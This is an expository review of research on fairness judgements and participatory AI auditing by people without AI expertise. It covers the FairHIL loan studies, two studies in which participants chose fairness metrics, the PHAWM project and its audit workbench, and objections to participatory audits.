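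Nakao and colleagues built these requests into a prototype called FairHIL. They left the choice of metrics out of the loan officers' version to keep it simple. This is slightly odd, because they had found that existing metrics fit the loan officers' idea of fairness poorly. Each group had only six people from one bank, so the workshops are good evidence that such differences exist, but not that loan officers in general think this way.

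In the second study, Nakao and colleagues held workshops with 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan who had applied for loans. The participants wanted to know every piece of information the model used and how much each piece counted. Several feared that the model was secretly using something like gender, and one objected to being stereotyped by postcode. They also wanted to change the weights and to send some cases to a human.

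The resulting prototype borrowed from explanatory debugging. It showed each application with a bar for every factor, and users could drag a bar to change that factor's weight. The researchers had 388 people use it online for 20 minutes. More than half had some experience of programming, AI or statistics, so the group wasn't typical of bank customers.

The model was unfair to foreigners by a metric called disparate impact, which divides one group's acceptance rate by another's. If a model accepts 43 of every 100 foreigners and 60 of every 100 citizens, its disparate impact is 43 ÷ 60, or about 0.72. A common minimum, taken from US law, is 0.8. The bank's original decisions scored 0.854, but the model trained on them scored 0.718, even though nobody had deliberately built in the bias.

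Many participants said they could find no systematic errors. Even so, they called decisions about foreign applicants unfair more often (24% of judgements, on average) than decisions about citizens (16%). When the researchers pooled participants' suggested weight changes, disparate impact rose to 0.814, just above the threshold.

The individual results were less encouraging. Of the 230 people who changed any weights, 115 made the model fairer by this metric and 115 made it less fair. The two groups gave nationality similar weights but differed more on other factors, such as credit risk and the type of loan. This suggests that a user could make the model less fair to foreigners without changing the weight for nationality.

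Participants also had no way to notice this, because the prototype didn't update the model as they worked. The researchers calculated the effects afterwards. The prototype therefore lacked the part of explanatory debugging that shows users what a correction has done, and the study doesn't show whether people would have done better with it.

The pooled result has two other limitations. The researchers applied the new weights only to the applications that participants had corrected, so they didn't test whether the improvement would carry over to new applicants. They also didn't report whether the corrected model was still accurate. This matters because a model that accepted everyone would have a perfect disparate impact of 1 but be useless to the bank.

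Nakao and colleagues also looked for cultural differences, using published scores for each participant's country. People from countries that score high on "uncertainty avoidance", or discomfort with ambiguity, called more decisions unfair. But 345 of the 388 participants were from Europe, and a country's score may not describe any one person in it well. The split among individuals matters more to anyone designing such a system. Averaging many people's corrections brought the model over the threshold, but a bank that applied the corrections of one of these users, chosen at random, would have been as likely to make the model less fair as fairer.

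## Fairness judgements and audits by people without AI expertise

In the loan study, the researchers averaged people's corrections to a model. The participants never met, and the researchers chose the fairness metric. Lin Luo of Glasgow has since led two studies, with Stumpf as last author, in which people with no AI background chose the metrics themselves.

### Agreeing on a metric

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 people for *EARN Fairness* (Explain, Ask, Review, Negotiate) and gave them a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each person spent an hour with software that explained eight fairness metrics. They picked their top three and said how much unfairness would be acceptable. The researchers then formed three teams, splitting up people with similar preferences so that each team would have differences to negotiate. Each team had an hour to reach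 a unanimous choice.

Demographic parity, the most widely used metric in fairness research, requires a model to accept the same share of each group. Nobody put it first. The most popular first choice, with seven votes, was conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. An invented example with 100 younger and 100 older applicants shows the difference:

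| | Younger applicants accepted | Older applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low savings | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| High savings | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Everyone | 48 of 100 (48%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The model has a gap of 20 percentage points between the age groups under demographic parity, but no gap under conditional statistical parity with savings as the condition. Participants liked the conditional metric because it compared similar people. One participant noticed that age itself affects things like employment and credit history. Comparing only people with similar records can therefore hide a disadvantage that comes with being young.

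On average, participants would accept a gap of about 9 percentage points between groups. Luo and colleagues call this stricter than the law, but the comparison is loose because the US minimum of 0.8 is a ratio, while the participants' limits were differences. If a bank accepts 50% of one group, it can accept as little as 40% of the other under the US minimum, a 10-point gap that is close to what the participants allowed.

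All three teams reached agreement without help from the researchers, though not easily. The first team voted out the least popular metrics until two were left, then split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision would change if only the applicant's gender, for example, were different. They settled on conditional statistical parity as the main test and counterfactual fairness as a backup for when somebody complained. In the second team, everyone explained their preferences but nobody changed their mind, so they combined metrics too. The third team held a debate, which two members dominated, and put counterfactual fairness first.

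Combining metrics let everyone keep the one they preferred, but it may only have postponed the disagreement, because improving a model on one metric can make it worse on another. The teams didn't have to produce a model that did well on both.

### What people count as unfair

The second study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), dropped the negotiation and looked more closely at individual judgements. Thirty people worked through the same credit data individually, in sessions of nearly two hours. They chose the features on which the model shouldn't discriminate, ranked them, and gave each one a metric and a limit. They could also invent a metric.

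AI experts who use this dataset often check only age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants chose six features on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. Fifteen people picked whether the applicant had given a phone number, which one participant called "nonsense" as a basis for judging anyone. Ten picked the purpose of the loan. Twenty used different metrics for different features, and this time nobody chose demographic parity. Ten people changed their ranking after working with the metrics, so a quick survey might have recorded opinions that people would soon revise.

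These figures cover only 26 of the 30 participants. Luo and colleagues left out four who, like the loan officers in the earlier Fujitsu workshops, thought fairness meant judging everyone by their ability to repay. This kept the analysis consistent, but it removed the people whose idea of fairness fitted the software least. The sample was also unusually well educated, as 29 of the 30 had a degree. Even so, nine people said it took considerable time and effort to understand the metrics and terms, which suggests that a more typical group would need more help.

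### PHAWM

Stumpf's largest project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), studies participatory auditing, in which an AI system's stakeholders assess it. These stakeholders include users and decision subjects (the people about whom the system makes or informs decisions) who have no AI training. The project covers the whole process, from deciding what could go wrong and who might be affected to choosing a metric and deciding what to do about the results.

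The £3.5 million project runs from March 2024 to March 2028, according to Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM*, though the researchers date the start of work to May 2024. Glasgow leads it, with Edinburgh, King's College London, Sheffield, Stirling, Strathclyde and York. The team is studying four areas:

| Use case | AI systems | Main partners | Possible auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Prediction of emergency hospital admissions; a prototype for assessing young children's attachment to their caregivers | Public Health Scotland, NHS National Services Scotland | Patients, parents, health professionals |
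| Media content | Search rankings; hate-speech detection | Istella, a search company | Moderators, users |
| Cultural heritage | Generative AI that describes and summarises historical collections | National Library of Scotland, Museum Data Service, David Livingstone Birthplace | Curators, users of the collections |
| Collaborative content generation | Wikipedia articles written with AI, especially on health and in languages other than English | Wikimedia | Editors, readers, fact-checkers |

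The admissions system, Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA), is a good example of why patients' views might matter. It covers about 80% of people living in Scotland and estimates every month how likely each of them is to need emergency hospital admission in the next year. AI experts have already found bias in it, but outsiders can't easily check for more because the detailed data aren't public.

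*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on SPARRA held in late 2024. The researchers chose 12 people from 96 volunteers, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups, and nine remained by the third workshop. The participants rated seven possible harms. Their clear top concern was that inaccurate scores for patients with "low resource access" could delay their diagnoses. This is plausible because someone who rarely manages to see a doctor has few medical records for a model to use.

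Turning this worry into a test was much harder. The participants suggested comparing average scores for patients with and without good access to resources, using income or employment to distinguish the two groups, but SPARRA's data contain neither measure.

The suggested test also has a weakness. Suppose 10% of poorer patients and 6% of other patients go on to need emergency admission, but the model gives both groups an average risk of 6%. The model passes because the average scores are equal, even though it underestimates the risk to poorer patients. A better test would compare each group's scores with its actual admission rate. The participants had found a serious possible harm, but they needed a statistician's help to measure it.

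### The workbench

PHAWM released its workbench, a free, open-source tool that takes people through an audit, in February 2026. Penny Johnston of Stirling did much of the programming, according to the University of Stirling's *PHAWM publicity* (2026). The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes four stages. Suppose a clinic wants to audit a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments:

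1. The clinic, as the "audit instigator", describes the program in plain language.
2. It invites stakeholders, such as receptionists, patients and carers.
3. Each participant names possible impacts, good or bad, and chooses a way to measure them. A carer might worry that the program wrongly flags patients who depend on buses, and set a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference between their error rate and everyone else's. If the program wrongly flags 18% of bus users and 10% of other patients, it fails the carer's test.
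4. The clinic collects the results and can use them to draw up an action plan.

Participants set their own criteria, so a receptionist with a limit of 10 points would pass the same program. The clinic then has to decide how to interpret the disagreement.

The written method behind the tool is an interactive diagram. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson explain that its steps depend on whether the AI is predictive or generative and on how much of the system the auditors can inspect. They also prefer the word "event" to "harm", partly because an event can be good or bad.

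*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published study of what auditors without AI expertise need. It reports co-design workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents, using SPARRA and the child-attachment prototype as examples. The 17 participants may include the 12 from the earlier SPARRA workshops, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

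Participants wanted to be involved from the design stage, and they named impacts that existing lists of AI risks and harms don't include. They again found measurement daunting, though step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. They also felt constrained by the choice between pass and fail and asked for a third option, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). The university's February description of the workbench mentions only pass and fail.

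These workshops are useful for designing an audit tool, but they don't show how well audits with the finished tool work. To find out, researchers would need to test whether different groups find the same problems in a system and whether those problems are real.

Some people outside the project have had a chance to try the workbench. One HealthTech's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2026) advertised a two-hour session in Edinburgh that June, in which PHAWM researchers would guide participants through an audit of an existing AI system. In February the team was still developing training and support for certification. Certification will probably be harder than training, because a certificate needs a common standard and the workbench lets each participant set a different one. Negotiation of the kind Luo and colleagues studied could help produce such a standard.

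### Stumpf's case for participatory audits

Stumpf's public argument is mainly about who has the relevant knowledge. When the workbench came out, she said the people who usually audit AI understand the technology but "may lack insight into the social or cultural impacts". People who use a system or live with its decisions know more about those impacts, but they rarely get to influence its development. In a statement for Responsible AI UK, she said PHAWM would return "auditing power" to those who know best how AI could affect the project's four fields.

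In the same February statement, Stumpf said that predictive and generative AI systems could help organisations improve their services, but that humans must monitor and regularly audit them because of bias and inaccuracy. She also recommended the workbench to organisations deciding whether to buy an AI product. She has described the EU's 2024 AI Act as an attempt to limit the harm from badly designed systems, and PHAWM as a practical way for people to identify and report such harm.

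Stumpf's argument is persuasive about what audits should look for. The SPARRA participants were mainly concerned about access to care, which someone checking only the model's overall accuracy could easily overlook. The argument is less persuasive as a case for having people without AI expertise run the whole audit, since participants in both sets of workshops struggled with measurement.

### Objections

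One objection is that participation can be tokenistic. Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research articles on participatory AI design and interviewed 12 of their authors. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most projects consulted people about details such as the user interface but did not let them make the main decisions about the data, the model or its uses. A survey in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that 32% of respondents thought their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people.

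O'Hara and colleagues say they designed PHAWM's method to avoid "participation-washing" by giving users control of the process. The workbench lets participants choose the impacts, metrics and limits, which is more control than most of the projects in Delgado's review offered. But the instigator still describes the system and decides whom to invite, so a company could describe its own product too favourably and invite its most satisfied customers.

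Di Campli San Vito has called participatory auditing "a potential new selling point for AI", but a firm that mainly wants a selling point has little reason to invite its critics. The project's description on the Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* page describes a related danger, "fairwashing", in which the choice of metric makes a system look fairer than it is.

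A second objection is that an audit changes little if the auditors have no power over whether an organisation uses the system. In the workbench, a participant can fail a system, but the instigator decides what happens next. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which auditors must be free from pressure by anyone who develops, operates, funds or manages the system. An audit that a developer starts, staffs and interprets would be unlikely to meet that standard.

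PHAWM's approach includes certification, which could give a failed audit consequences if buyers or regulators required a certificate. Audits before purchase can have consequences sooner, because a hospital that dislikes the results can decide not to buy the product. Neither measure helps patients whose hospital already uses the system and doesn't want to change it.

Researchers could at least follow what happens to the findings. For *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users audited an image generator, and the researchers then interviewed 10 industry practitioners about the auditing tool. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) showed four practitioners a dashboard of reports by 71 student auditors. A practitioner's opinion of a report doesn't show whether the product will change. In a similar study of SPARRA, researchers could ask the people who run it which of the patients' concerns they would act on, and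 check a year later whether they had.

The third objection is that people without technical training may miss technical faults. For example, participants in Luo's second study most often chose counterfactual fairness, a metric that can miss unequal outcomes between groups. A lender's model might ignore gender but penalise part-time work, which more women do. Changing only an applicant's gender would not change the decision, so the model would pass even though women as a group could still do worse. Similarly, one participant in the first study noticed that changing an applicant's age made almost no difference to the model's predictions, although the gap between age groups was obvious.

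O'Hara and colleagues reply that experts have blind spots too, and they cite case studies in which ordinary users found harms that formal testing had missed. These cases are a good reason to include users, but they don't show that users would catch what experts catch. PHAWM's method also gives experts more detailed material, so the two groups could work together. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends bringing in technical, legal and other specialists while an audit is being planned. In the SPARRA case, a statistician at that stage could have replaced the comparison of average scores with a better test and pointed out that the income data were missing.

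Researchers can measure how much participants miss. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), the researchers built a search system for a participatory audit and planted manipulated results in it, so they knew what there was to find. PHAWM could likewise plant faults in a test system, give it to patients, AI specialists and mixed groups, and count what each group finds.
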